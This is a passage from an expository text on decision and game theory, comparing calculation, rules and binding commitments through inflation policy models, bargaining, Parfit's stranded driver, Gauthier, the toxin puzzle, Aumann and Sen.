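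## Choosing between calculation, a rule and a binding commitment

When an agent loses by calculating, the right remedy depends on what caused the loss. Training can improve how a model reasons, but better reasoning doesn't help every such agent. In Frank's example, Jones correctly works out that going to court would cost him more than his briefcase is worth, but he loses because Smith can work that out too.

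| Cause of the loss | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy estimates | Chosen options keep turning out worse than estimated, even with nobody else involved | Shrink the estimates or follow a simple rule |
| Visible dispositions | Others treat the agent worse because they foresee what it will do | Make a commitment that others can check |
| Identical reasoning | Everyone makes a best reply, and everyone would prefer another outcome | Make an enforceable agreement or change the game |
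| Wrong score | The agent gets what it aimed at and is sorry to have it | Correct the utility function |

It makes sense to check first whether the agent's utility function reflects what she wants. For example, a bettor who maximises expected money but would rather have a good chance of ending up richer needs a different utility function. A rule for dealing with other players won't help her.

We can tell the other causes apart by asking whether an agent would gain by secretly changing how it chooses. An investor who starts to shrink noisy estimates gains even if nobody knows, and so does a driver who keeps to her usual road because her judgement fails Heiner's condition. A temper helps Jones only if Smith knows about it, so Jones needs a commitment that Smith can check. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches to cooperation loses whether or not the partner knows, so both players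 have to change together. If they agree to an enforceable fine of 3 for defecting, the defector's payoffs fall from 5 and 1 to 2 and −2, and cooperating becomes the best reply to either choice. In the traveler's dilemma, the manager could change the game by reducing the bonus, since people claim more when it is small.

A rule isn't a commitment if the agent can drop it at any time. Others will then trust the rule only as far as they expect the agent to gain by keeping it.

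### Why a promise of zero inflation fails

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that picks the best policy at every moment can do worse than one that has to follow a rule, even if it knows exactly what its policies do and considers the whole future. This can happen because people act today on what they expect the government to do later. According to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, discretion had seemed at least as good as any rule until 1977, because a government that wanted the results of a rule could simply choose the same policy.

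"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. But once houses are there, the best policy is to protect them with dams. People who know this build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. A law against building would have avoided the cost of both the houses and the dams. Similarly, once someone has invented a new product, it would be best to let everyone copy it. But a government that cancelled patents for this reason would discourage future inventors.

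Their main example is inflation. When prices rise faster than people expected, unemployment falls for a time, so a government may want to surprise people. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the problem in a form that is easy to calculate. Suppose a policymaker gains 4 for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expected, and loses half the square of inflation. If inflation is π and people expected e, the payoff is

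4(π − e) − π²/2.

People form their expectations first, so the policymaker takes e as given. Slightly higher inflation brings a benefit of 4 per point and a loss of π per point, so the best choice is π = 4, whatever people expected.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 4 | 4 | 0 − 8 = −8 |
| A rule that people trust and the policymaker keeps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
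| A rule that people trust and the policymaker breaks | 0 | 4 | 16 − 8 = 8 |

Under discretion, people can work out that the policymaker will choose 4, so they expect it and nobody is surprised. The policymaker gets the harm of inflation without the benefit. Choosing zero without warning would be even worse, yielding −16 when people expect 4. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, contrasts this problem with the usual complaints about greedy rulers and conflicting interests, because it arises even if all households have the same tastes.

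A promise of zero inflation would raise the payoff from −8 to 0 if people believed it. But once they believe it, the policymaker can gain 8 by breaking it. Barro and Gordon ask whether the fear of losing people's trust could prevent this. Suppose that after a broken promise, people expect inflation of 4 for one period and then trust the policymaker again. Breaking the promise gains 8 now but lowers the next period's payoff from 0 to −8. If the policymaker values a payoff in the next period at a fraction q of the same payoff now, that loss counts for only 8q, which is less than 8. The policymaker would therefore break the promise, and people who can see this never believe it.

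A less ambitious promise can work. If the policymaker promises inflation of p, they gain (4 − p)²/2 by breaking the promise and lose q(16 − p²)/2 from the punishment. The punishment is large enough to deter them if p is at least 4(1 − q)/(1 + q). With q at 0.9, the lowest credible promise is about 0.2, which is nearly as good as zero. With q at 0.5, it is 1.33, and the payoff is about −0.9 per period. Barro and Gordon expect high inflation in wartime because a government then cares most about the present, which makes q low.

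Longer distrust makes promises more credible. If people never trusted the policymaker again, a promise of zero inflation would hold whenever q was at least one half. But Barro and Gordon have no satisfactory way to determine how long distrust would last. If inflation also depends on events outside the policymaker's control, people will sometimes punish a policymaker who kept the promise, so endless distrust is probably not best. Reputation also fails if everyone knows which period is the last, as it does in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. A policymaker who can't rely on reputation needs a law or an institution that makes the promise binding.

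### Treating different games alike

Some people commit themselves by refusing to distinguish between cases. A shop may reject a late return even in exceptional circumstances because "it is against our policy". *Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2015) models this kind of behaviour. Its title is a term associated with the game theorist Robert Aumann for rules that do well on average over many situations. In the model, each player first decides which games to bundle together and treat as the same. Chance then selects a game. Each player sees how the other has bundled the games, and must act the same way in every game in a bundle.

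In their first example, players face either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, with equal probability. In both games, mutual cooperation gives each player 9, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0. The games differ only in what a player gets by defecting on a cooperator. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 9.5, so defecting is always better. In the stag hunt it is 8.5, so cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator.

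Players who treat the games separately both defect in the prisoner's dilemma and each earn 1. Even if they cooperate in the stag hunt and earn 9, they average only 5. If both players bundle the games, defecting on a cooperator earns 9 on average, which is no better than cooperating. They can therefore cooperate in both games and earn 9 each time.

A player could secretly tell the games apart and defect only in the prisoner's dilemma. This gains 0.5 in half the games, or 0.25 on average. But a partner who notices will expect defection in half the games. Cooperating would then earn the partner at most 4.5 on average and defecting 4.75, so the partner defects in both. The player then gets 1 instead of 9 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0 instead of 9 in the stag hunt, an average loss of 8.5. Bundling therefore survives if partners notice at least one such deviation in 35. It would not survive if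 partners could never notice, just as hidden distortions don't help a firm.

Bundling does not have to cover every game. In another example, two people can trade in three equally likely situations. In the first, one gains 5 from trading and the other loses 1. In the second, their positions are reversed. In the third, both lose 5. If each agrees only to trades that benefit them, they never trade, because both have to agree. If they trade whenever their combined gain is positive, however it is divided, each earns 4/3 on average.

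Heller and Winter apply the same idea to Selten's chain store. A store that ignores how many towns remain can't reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the chance of another competitor is always the same, and that one price war would keep all later competitors out, while accepting one competitor would lead them all to enter. With the payoffs given earlier, fighting is then at least as good as accepting if that chance is 40% or more.

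Bundling doesn't help when players always agree on which outcome is best, because it can only make them miss that outcome in some games. It also doesn't help when one player's gain is always the other's loss. More generally, according to Heller and Winter, treating each game separately is an equilibrium if every game has an equilibrium that neither player could improve on by choosing first and letting the other see the choice. That equilibrium may still be a poor one. Both games in their first example meet this condition, yet players who bundle them earn 9 instead of 5.

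### When others exploit a rule, or conditions change

Others can use a predictable rule against the agent that follows it. If a shop never prosecutes thefts of less than $50, thieves who know this will take goods worth $49. The owner can recognise this exploitation because thefts cluster just below the limit and become more common as people learn the rule. A goalkeeper who always dives to the left has the same problem, and would do better to choose a side at random.

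Heller and Winter prove that a bundle can't survive in games of pure conflict if the opponent has even a tiny chance of overlooking a deviation. An agent that went back to playing each game separately would lose nothing if the opponent noticed, and would gain if the opponent didn't.

A rule can also fail because conditions change, even when nobody is trying to exploit it. In the example with two games, bundling works only if the prisoner's dilemma makes up no more than half of the encounters. If its share rises to 60% and the payoffs within each game stay the same, defecting on a partner who always cooperates earns 9.1 on average, so the players no longer have a reason to cooperate.

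Milton Friedman's proposal that the money supply should grow at a fixed rate has a similar weakness. As the economics blog Uneasy Money explains, if people want to hold more money and the supply doesn't respond, there is too little of it. An agent can tell that the environment has changed if results get worse even among people who know nothing about the rule. It can prepare for this by setting a date to review the rule, which is safer than reconsidering whenever it feels tempted.

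Returning to calculation doesn't always solve the problem, because a new policy can change how people behave. Kydland and Prescott credit this point to the economist Robert Lucas. They examined what happens when a government estimates how people behave, chooses the best policy for that behaviour, and repeats the process after people adjust. In some of their models the process never settled, and attempts to stabilise the economy made it less stable. In most, it settled on a policy that was best at each moment but worse than a good rule.

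### Races to commit

In the inflation example only the policymaker needs to commit, but in a negotiation both sides may try to commit. Suppose two people can divide $10. Before they talk, each can pay 10 cents to bind themselves to demand the whole sum. If only one person does this, the other gives in and gets nothing. If neither does, they take $5 each. If both do, they can't agree and neither gets any of the $10.

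They wouldn't both wait, because either could pay 10 cents to commit and end up with $9.90. They also wouldn't both pay to commit to an even split, because if one committed to taking $5, the other could get the remaining $5 without paying. One possible result is that one person commits and takes everything. If neither knows who will give in, each may choose at random. They are then indifferent between committing and waiting only if each commits 98% of the time. Both therefore commit in about 96% of negotiations, and each ends up with an average of 10 cents.

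This is a simplified version of the model in Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*. They find that when commitments are easy to make and never fail, either one side gets everything or conflict is very likely. Being able to commit helps an agent only if the other side doesn't also commit. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, study commitments that wear off at random. The negotiators begin with incompatible offers and hold out until one commitment lapses. The final terms are more equal when commitments tend to lapse sooner.

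A negotiator who tries to avoid conflict by first checking what the other side has committed to can end up worse off. DiGiovanni explains why in *Taboo "equilibrium"*, which is about bargaining between AI systems. Suppose Alice commits to demand $5 from anyone who hasn't checked her commitment and $8 from anyone who has, because people who check are likely to give in. If Bob checks and gives in, he gets $2. If he commits to demand $5 without checking, he gets $5 when their demands are compatible and nothing when they aren't. He therefore does better on average by not checking if he thinks the chance of compatible demands is above 40%. A commitment to lower his demand whenever the two demands conflict has the same weakness, because Alice can demand more from anyone who has made it.

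Bob might hope that Alice reasons as he does and will therefore choose a compatible demand. DiGiovanni replies that two agents can follow the same decision theory and still model the situation differently or notice different evidence. He thinks none of these methods guarantees agreement, though he doesn't think conflict is inevitable.

People seem to handle such situations better than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 participants play 16 rounds of an ultimatum game, with a new partner each time. Each pair had €12 to divide, and a refusal left the proposer with €2 and the responder with nothing. In one version, responders could first commit to a minimum share. A selfish responder should have demanded €10, but nobody did, and most committed to about half. In another version, both players could commit at the same time, and they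 tended to choose an equal split.

In the late rounds, nearly all pairs reached agreement in both versions that allowed commitment, while refusals continued to waste money when nobody could commit. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results. The participants also had an obvious fair division to aim for. Negotiators who disagree about what is fair may find it much harder to make compatible commitments.

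### Whether a rule should have an override

Sometimes keeping a rule is worse than breaking it. If Smith steals the briefcase despite Jones's temper, the threat has failed, so carrying it out only makes Jones poorer, unless it deters somebody else later. An override would let Jones drop his rule in cases like this. It would also help an agent facing an emergency it didn't foresee when it made its rule.

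But other people take the override into account. If Jones allows himself not to sue when suing costs more than the briefcase is worth, the exception covers the thefts his threat was meant to deter, and Smith can steal the briefcase without being sued. An exception for days when Jones is in hospital would weaken the threat much less, provided that Smith can't predict or cause his hospital stays.

An extension of the inflation example measures the loss from an override. Suppose surprise inflation is worth 2 per point in quiet years and 6 in emergencies, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. People form their expectations before they know which kind is coming. The last column gives the policymaker's average payoff.

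| Policy | Quiet years | Emergencies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Zero inflation in every year | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero, but 2 in emergencies that everyone can verify | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| Zero, but 2 whenever the policymaker declares an emergency | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| −2 in quiet years and 2 in emergencies | −6 | 10 | 2 |

An override that everyone can verify raises the average from 0 to 1. If the policymaker alone decides what counts as an emergency, declaring one always looks better at the time, even in a quiet year. People therefore expect inflation of 2 every year, and the average falls to −2. This leaves the policymaker worse off than under a strict rule, though still better off than under complete discretion. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, define discretion as a rule that gives no guarantees about future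 behaviour, and an override that nobody can check brings a rule closer to discretion.

The last row is Barro and Gordon's ideal rule, which demands the most discipline. In quiet years the policymaker has to let prices fall, even though zero inflation would be better at that moment and falling prices may cause a recession. Letting prices fall in these years keeps expected inflation at zero, which makes surprise inflation more valuable in an emergency. A policymaker who overrode the rule in quiet years because it was doing obvious harm would lose that benefit. Barro and Gordon also show that reputation alone can't enforce the ideal rule in their model.

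An override can drive a partner away even if it applies only when the stakes are very high. In the envelope game, player 2 leaves a partner who looks at how large the temptation is, and a player with such an override has to look to know whether it applies. High stakes are a good reason for an override only if the other side would also accept the exception or can't exploit it.

DiGiovanni mentions a type of override, called a renegotiation program, that is designed to meet this condition. An agent makes its original demand but agrees to renegotiate if that demand leads to conflict. The offer applies only if the other side would have made the same demand without it, so anyone who asks for more because of the offer loses the chance to renegotiate. To apply this test, an agent needs to know what the other side would have demanded without the offer. Computer programs that can read each other's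 code might be able to find out, but human negotiators usually can't.

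## What counts as a rational choice when others are reasoning too

An agent that never overrides its rule will sometimes knowingly harm itself, as Jones does when he spends $300 on a lawsuit over a $200 briefcase. The lawsuit wastes his money, but he may still be better off with a disposition to sue than without one. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether "rational" applies to his act, the disposition behind it, the plan or rule it belongs to, or the goal it serves.

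Their answers differ in the case of Parfit's driver, whose car broke down in the desert. He promised a stranger $1,000 for a ride home, which was worth $1 million to him. The stranger believed him and drove him home. Suppose the stranger can't make him pay, nobody else will ever hear about it, and the two will never meet again. The driver already has what he bargained for. Is it rational for him to pay?

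### Making oneself irrational

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examines the Self-interest Theory, which holds that each person's one supremely rational aim is that their own life go as well as possible. Once home, a driver who never acts against this aim keeps the $1,000, because paying it would bring him nothing. But that driver would never have got home, because his face would have shown that he was not going to pay.

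Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating when people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well as a result. He sets aside people who make mistakes, such as a thief who steals whenever he expects to escape and keeps getting caught, and considers people who never make a mistake but still do worse because of the kind of person they are. One example is Kate, a writer who cares more about her books than about her happiness. She often works until she collapses and is then depressed for a while. If she cared less about the books, she would avoid this, but writing would bore her and she would be less happy overall.

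Parfit argues that such cases don't refute the theory. The theory gives the driver only the aim that his life go well, and he will do better if he becomes trustworthy, so according to the theory he should become trustworthy if he can. Parfit compares the theory to a doctor's advice that a patient move to a healthier climate. If the patient refuses and dies, the advice wasn't at fault.

But the driver would then be making himself act irrationally by the theory's own standard. Parfit thinks any plausible theory must sometimes recommend this. In his example, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The robber will probably kill the whole family even if the man obeys. The man swallows a drug that briefly makes him irrational, and tells the robber to go ahead and kill the children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber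 can only flee. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality", since it was rational to take the drug but what the man does under its influence is irrational.

On this view, the driver had good reason to become trustworthy, but he acts irrationally when he pays. He couldn't have avoided the problem by simply deciding in the desert to pay. Parfit argues that people can't decide to do what they know they won't do, and a driver who never acts against his own interest knows that he won't pay.

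The Self-interest Theory might imply that everyone should believe some other theory. Parfit answers that a theory can be true even if believing it does harm. He defends the Self-interest Theory only against the charge that it is self-defeating, and later in the book he rejects it for other reasons.

### Judging the disposition

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tries to show that moral constraints on the pursuit of one's own interest can be rational. As MacIntosh outlines the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally towards people who share it, because this gives the highest utility anyone can achieve in practice. Once someone has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. On this view, the driver who pays acts rationally because being trustworthy got him home.

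It would be better still to look trustworthy and then cheat. Gauthier replies that people are too "translucent" for this, meaning that others can partly see their intentions. His argument therefore depends on how well people read one another. The agents he calls constrained maximisers cooperate with anyone they take to be another constrained maximiser and defect on everyone else. In the prisoner's dilemma, they earn what the honest people in the model based on Frank's would earn if checking were free. When nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, they therefore do better than ordinary maximisers only if they are more than twice as likely to cooperate with each other as with an ordinary maximiser by mistake. If they make up a share r of the population, the ratio of these two probabilities has to be above (1 + 3r)/(2r), which is 2.5 when r is one half and 6.5 when it is one tenth. The strangers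 in the experiments that Sparks and colleagues combined fell short of even the lowest threshold, a ratio of two.

The driver's case is much less demanding. A driver who would pay gains $999,000 whenever the stranger trusts him, and one who would not pay gains $1 million. Being willing to pay is better if the stranger trusts honest drivers just over 0.1% more often than dishonest ones. But by Gauthier's standard, whether it is rational to pay now depends on how well the stranger could read the driver's face when deciding whether to trust him. If the driver had a perfect poker face, a disposition to cheat would have served him better, and it would be rational to keep the money.

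Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that a useful disposition can still produce irrational acts. In his example, two men live on an island, and neither can hide his intentions. The first has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so he uses threats to enslave the second. The second frees himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. The first then forgets about this change and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. It was rational for the second man to become disposed to ignore threats, but it is irrational for him to ignore this one, because he would die to keep a coconut.

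Parfit tests three versions of Gauthier's principle on this example. The versions differ in what the agent must have reason to believe about a disposition before acting on it is rational.

| What the agent must have reason to believe | The coconut | The driver's debt |
|---|---|---|
| When he acquired it, that it would make his life go better | Refuse and die | Pay |
| Now, that acquiring it has made his life go better | Refuse and die, if it once saved his life | Pay |
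| Now, that having it at present makes his life go better | Hand it over | Keep the money |

Gauthier once accepted that it was rational to refuse and die. He later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. A man facing death over a coconut usually has no such reason. Parfit changes the story so that ignoring threats has already saved the man's life and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The past benefit outweighs the present harm, so Gauthier's revised principle still implies that the man should refuse and die.

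The principle avoids this result if it depends only on whether the disposition is useful now. But trustworthiness helped the driver while he was bargaining and is no use to him at home, so this version allows him to keep the money. Gauthier could not then draw the conclusion he wanted about promises.

Gauthier also argued, in a debate about nuclear deterrence, that if it is rational to adopt a policy, the acts it requires can't be irrational. Parfit replied that such a policy succeeds because of the intention to act, and the act itself is only an unwelcome side effect. The driver got his ride because he intended to pay, and would still have had it if he had then changed his mind.

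Gauthier also argues that people would do better if they believed his principle. Parfit answers that a belief can be useful but false, as it would be if a demon rewarded everyone who believed that rational people must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie.

### Judging the plan

McClennen, in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, discusses Gauthier's claim that it can be rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximising one's own utility. McClennen himself proposes resolute choice, in which an agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out even if one of its steps no longer looks best by itself.

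*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) tests this idea. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention, and any money you win arrives in the morning. You are then free not to drink. The contract forbids hypnosis and outside incentives, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

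You would gladly be ill for a day to get $1 million. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you can foresee at midnight that you won't drink, you don't intend to drink. Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they want, just as they can't believe whatever they want. To intend to do something, you need a reason to do it, and you have no reason to drink.

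The driver's problem has the same structure, except that his face reveals his intention instead of a scanner. The main difference is that the driver owes the stranger something, while nobody is worse off if you pour the toxin away. Someone who would pay the stranger but not drink the toxin is probably motivated by the debt rather than by the value of sticking to a plan.

A resolute agent drinks the toxin. At midnight, she can either plan to drink it and do so, which brings $1 million and a day of illness, or not plan to drink it, which brings nothing. She would do better still to take the money and pour the toxin away, but she can't form the intention to drink if she foresees doing that. She therefore plans to drink it and does. A resolute driver pays for the same reason.

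*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* names Gauthier and McClennen as the most prominent dissenters from the view that ordinary agents can't win the prize. In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) criticises how both connect rationally forming an intention with rationally carrying it out.

Resolute agents need some limit on which plans they carry out, or they too might die over a coconut. Gauthier later adopted a modified form of resolute choice, in which agents drop a plan if carrying it out would leave them worse off than never having adopted it. The driver who pays is $999,000 better off than if he had never planned to pay, so he should keep to his plan. If Smith steals the briefcase, Jones loses $300 by suing but would have lost only $200 if he had never planned to sue, so he should drop the lawsuit. Smith can predict this, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't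 deter him. Modified resolute choice therefore makes promises credible but doesn't do the same for threats.

Resolute choice also makes the right act depend on the past in a way that many theorists reject. Suppose two people each have $1 million in the bank and a glass of toxin in front of them. One got the money by planning to drink, and the other got it because the scanner was faulty. Drinking would have the same effects for both, but according to resolute choice, only the one who planned to drink has a reason to do so.

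### Judging the rule

In *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, Aumann defines act rationality as choosing the best act in each situation, and rule rationality as choosing a rule that is best on the whole for each kind of situation. Rule rationality doesn't require anyone to make a plan, because people usually acquire these rules through evolution or learning and follow them without conscious thought.

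Aumann's main example is an ultimatum game with $100. Most proposers offer $35 or more, and responders accept. Some offer $20, which responders usually refuse. Aumann explains the refusals by a rule against letting people kick you in the stomach, which works through pride, insult and the desire for revenge. *A synthesis of behavioural and mainstream economics* (2019) argues that such rules usually work well but may fail in exceptional or contrived situations, because evolution responds to common ones. Aumann repeated this argument in a lecture, *The Evolution of Economic Behaviour* (2025).

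A driver with a rule of keeping promises pays, and guilt may make him do it. But it is hard to decide which cases belong under one rule. Suppose he makes 100 promises. In 90 cases others will find out whether he kept his word, and keeping it earns him $50 more than breaking it. In the other 10 nobody will find out, and keeping his word costs him $100. A rule of keeping every promise earns him $3,500 more than a rule of breaking them all. But a rule of keeping promises except when nobody will find out earns him another $1,000. If he keeps dividing the cases until each has its own rule, rule rationality becomes the same as act rationality.

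Heiner's condition gives a partial answer. The driver gains by making an exception for secret promises only if he is more than 4.5 times as likely to break his word when nobody will know as when somebody will. People who can't tell these situations apart that well should keep all their promises. This doesn't help with the test case, because the driver is certain that nobody will find out.

Another answer comes from Heller and Winter's model, where players choose which games to bundle and others can see their choice. If the stranger can see that the driver treats secret promises as a separate kind, he won't give the driver a ride, so the driver does better with a rule that covers both kinds. But the correct grouping then depends on what others can observe. If they can't see how the driver groups his promises, he has no reason to include the secret ones.

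Aumann says that evolution and experience determine the groups. That may explain why people have the rules they do, but it doesn't settle what a driver should do once he notices that his case is unusual. Aumann might even agree with Parfit that the act of paying is irrational, since Aumann's claim is about the rule.

### Judging the goal

All of these views assume that paying is bad for the driver and base the reason to pay on something else. In *Rational Fools*, Sen questioned whether rational people must aim only at their own welfare, and he distinguished sympathy from commitment. You act from sympathy if you try to stop torture because the thought of it makes you feel ill, and from commitment if the torture doesn't affect your welfare but you try to stop it because you think it is wrong.

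Sen illustrates the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The second asks which apple the first would have chosen, and he says the small one. "Then what are you complaining about?" the second replies, since the first boy got the small apple. If the first boy had wanted the small apple out of sympathy, he would have had no complaint. He is annoyed because he would have taken it only out of commitment to good manners.

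A driver who pays because he would otherwise feel guilty is still serving his own welfare. If he would feel no guilt either way and pays because he promised, he acts from commitment and knowingly leaves himself worse off. Sen argues that this can be rational, but that it means economists cannot assume people's choices reveal what is good for them.

Choices can look inconsistent to an observer who doesn't know the reasons for them. *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior* (Isaac, 1997) discusses Sen's example of someone who always takes the second largest piece of cake, out of politeness. Offered pieces of 100, 80 and 60 grams, she takes the 80-gram piece. If only the 80-gram and 60-gram pieces are left, she takes the 60-gram one. She seems to have reversed her preference between the two, but she has followed the same rule both times. Isaac argues that economists therefore have to make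 assumptions about people's motives before they can interpret their choices.

Isaac thinks that utility theory can include moral motives of this kind. If the driver weighs his promise against the money, he has a preference for keeping promises, and a large enough sum would make him break one. It is harder to include a driver who follows the rule without considering reasons in the situation for or against it.

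### Relying on shared reasoning

In 1983, Douglas Hofstadter argued that two ideal reasoners in the same position will make the same choice, just as two people who add up the same figures correctly get the same total without communicating. He concluded that each should make the choice that is best if both make it, and called this superrationality. In the prisoner's dilemma, superrational players cooperate, because each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

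Superrational players sometimes need to choose at random. In one of Hofstadter's examples, 20 people can each send a telegram, and a sender wins a fortune only if nobody else sends one. Sending costs nothing, so a maximiser always sends, and 20 maximisers win nothing. Superrational players each send with probability 1/20, which gives a 38% chance that exactly one person does.

Hofstadter tested the idea by asking 20 acquaintances to choose a single move to play against each of the others in a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Six cooperated and 14 defected, so these intelligent people didn't reason alike even though they faced the same problem. Each cooperator earned $15 and each defector $43, but everyone would have earned $57 if all 20 had cooperated.

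Suppose a player's partner will make the same choice as the player with probability a. If the player treats their own choice as evidence about the partner's, the expected payoff is 3a for cooperating and 5 − 4a for defecting. Cooperating is therefore better only if a is above 5/7, or about 71%. In Hofstadter's group, only about 56% of pairs made the same choice. Causal decision theorists would defect whatever a is, for the same reason that they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

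Superrationality has no direct answer for the driver, because he and the stranger are in different positions and the stranger has already acted. The driver could reason that if everybody who thought like him kept the money, nobody would give such people a ride, but he has already had his. That argument would give him a reason to pay only if he also treated his decision as one the stranger had already worked out, as functional decision theorists do.

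### The answers compared

| What it assesses | Should the driver pay? | What it must give up |
|---|---|---|
| Act (Parfit on the Self-interest Theory) | No, though he should have become someone who would | The idea that a rational person would never choose to become irrational |
| Disposition (Gauthier) | Yes, if strangers can read people well enough | The idea that an act with only bad effects is irrational |
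| Plan (McClennen) | Yes | The idea that only an act's effects count in its favour |
| Rule (Aumann) | Yes, if secret promises fall under the same rule as others | A clear answer in cases that someone could group differently |
| Goal (Sen) | Yes, if he is committed to keeping his word | The assumption that people choose what is best for themselves |
| Shared reasoning (Hofstadter) | No direct answer | Any use among people who reason differently |

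### Changing the game

Game theorists often reply that none of this requires a new definition of rationality because, by Binmore's rule, the payoffs must already include everything the players care about, such as guilt, pride and loyalty to a promise. On this view, the driver has no reason to pay if he still prefers to keep the money after counting all of these, and if he prefers to pay, then paying maximises his utility.

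They also treat a commitment as a change to the game. Suppose the trip costs the stranger $100 in time and fuel, so he will drive only if he expects to get the reward.

| Game | What the driver gains if he pays | If he keeps the money | Does the stranger drive him home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise and nothing else | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | No |
| Breaking a promise causes guilt that he would pay $5,000 to avoid | $999,000 | $995,000 | Yes, if he can see this |
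| An enforceable contract with a $2,000 penalty | $999,000 | $998,000 | Yes |

In each game, the driver does what is best for him once he is home, and the stranger predicts this correctly. Guilt or a contract gets him home without any change to the theory. Without either, he stays in the desert, but no choice open to him there would have led to a better result. If he could acquire a conscience beforehand, doing so would be an earlier move in a larger game, and a maximiser would make it.

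This reply keeps the definition of rational choice simple and directs attention to what can be changed, such as contracts, penalties and what people can observe. It also fits Parfit's view better than it first appears. A driver who acquires a conscience for his own benefit later does things that are bad for him by his original payoffs. Parfit calls this rational irrationality, which the game theorist describes as maximising with new payoffs.

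Explaining a choice by its payoffs can become empty in the same way as claiming that choices define utility. Isaac warns that economists could explain any puzzling choice by inventing a new source of utility. To avoid this, they need evidence of the driver's guilt other than his payment. For example, if avoiding guilt is worth $5,000 to him however large the promised reward, we would expect him to keep his word when he owes $1,000 and break it when he owes $10,000.

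The toxin puzzle is harder for the game theorist, because the contract forbids changing the game. A maximiser who cares only about money and her health can't win the $1 million, even though she would gladly drink the toxin to get it. Gauthier and McClennen disagree with the game theorist about whether people can bind themselves by a decision alone. They think she could win the money by deciding to drink and then doing so.

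If nobody can do this, no one can follow the advice to choose resolutely, and the driver needs a conscience or a contract instead. If some people can, they will get rides and prizes that maximisers miss, and anyone who judges only individual acts must say that these people behave irrationally whenever they pay or drink. Watching people keep their promises can't easily show whether anyone has this ability, because an observer would also have to rule out guilt as the motive.
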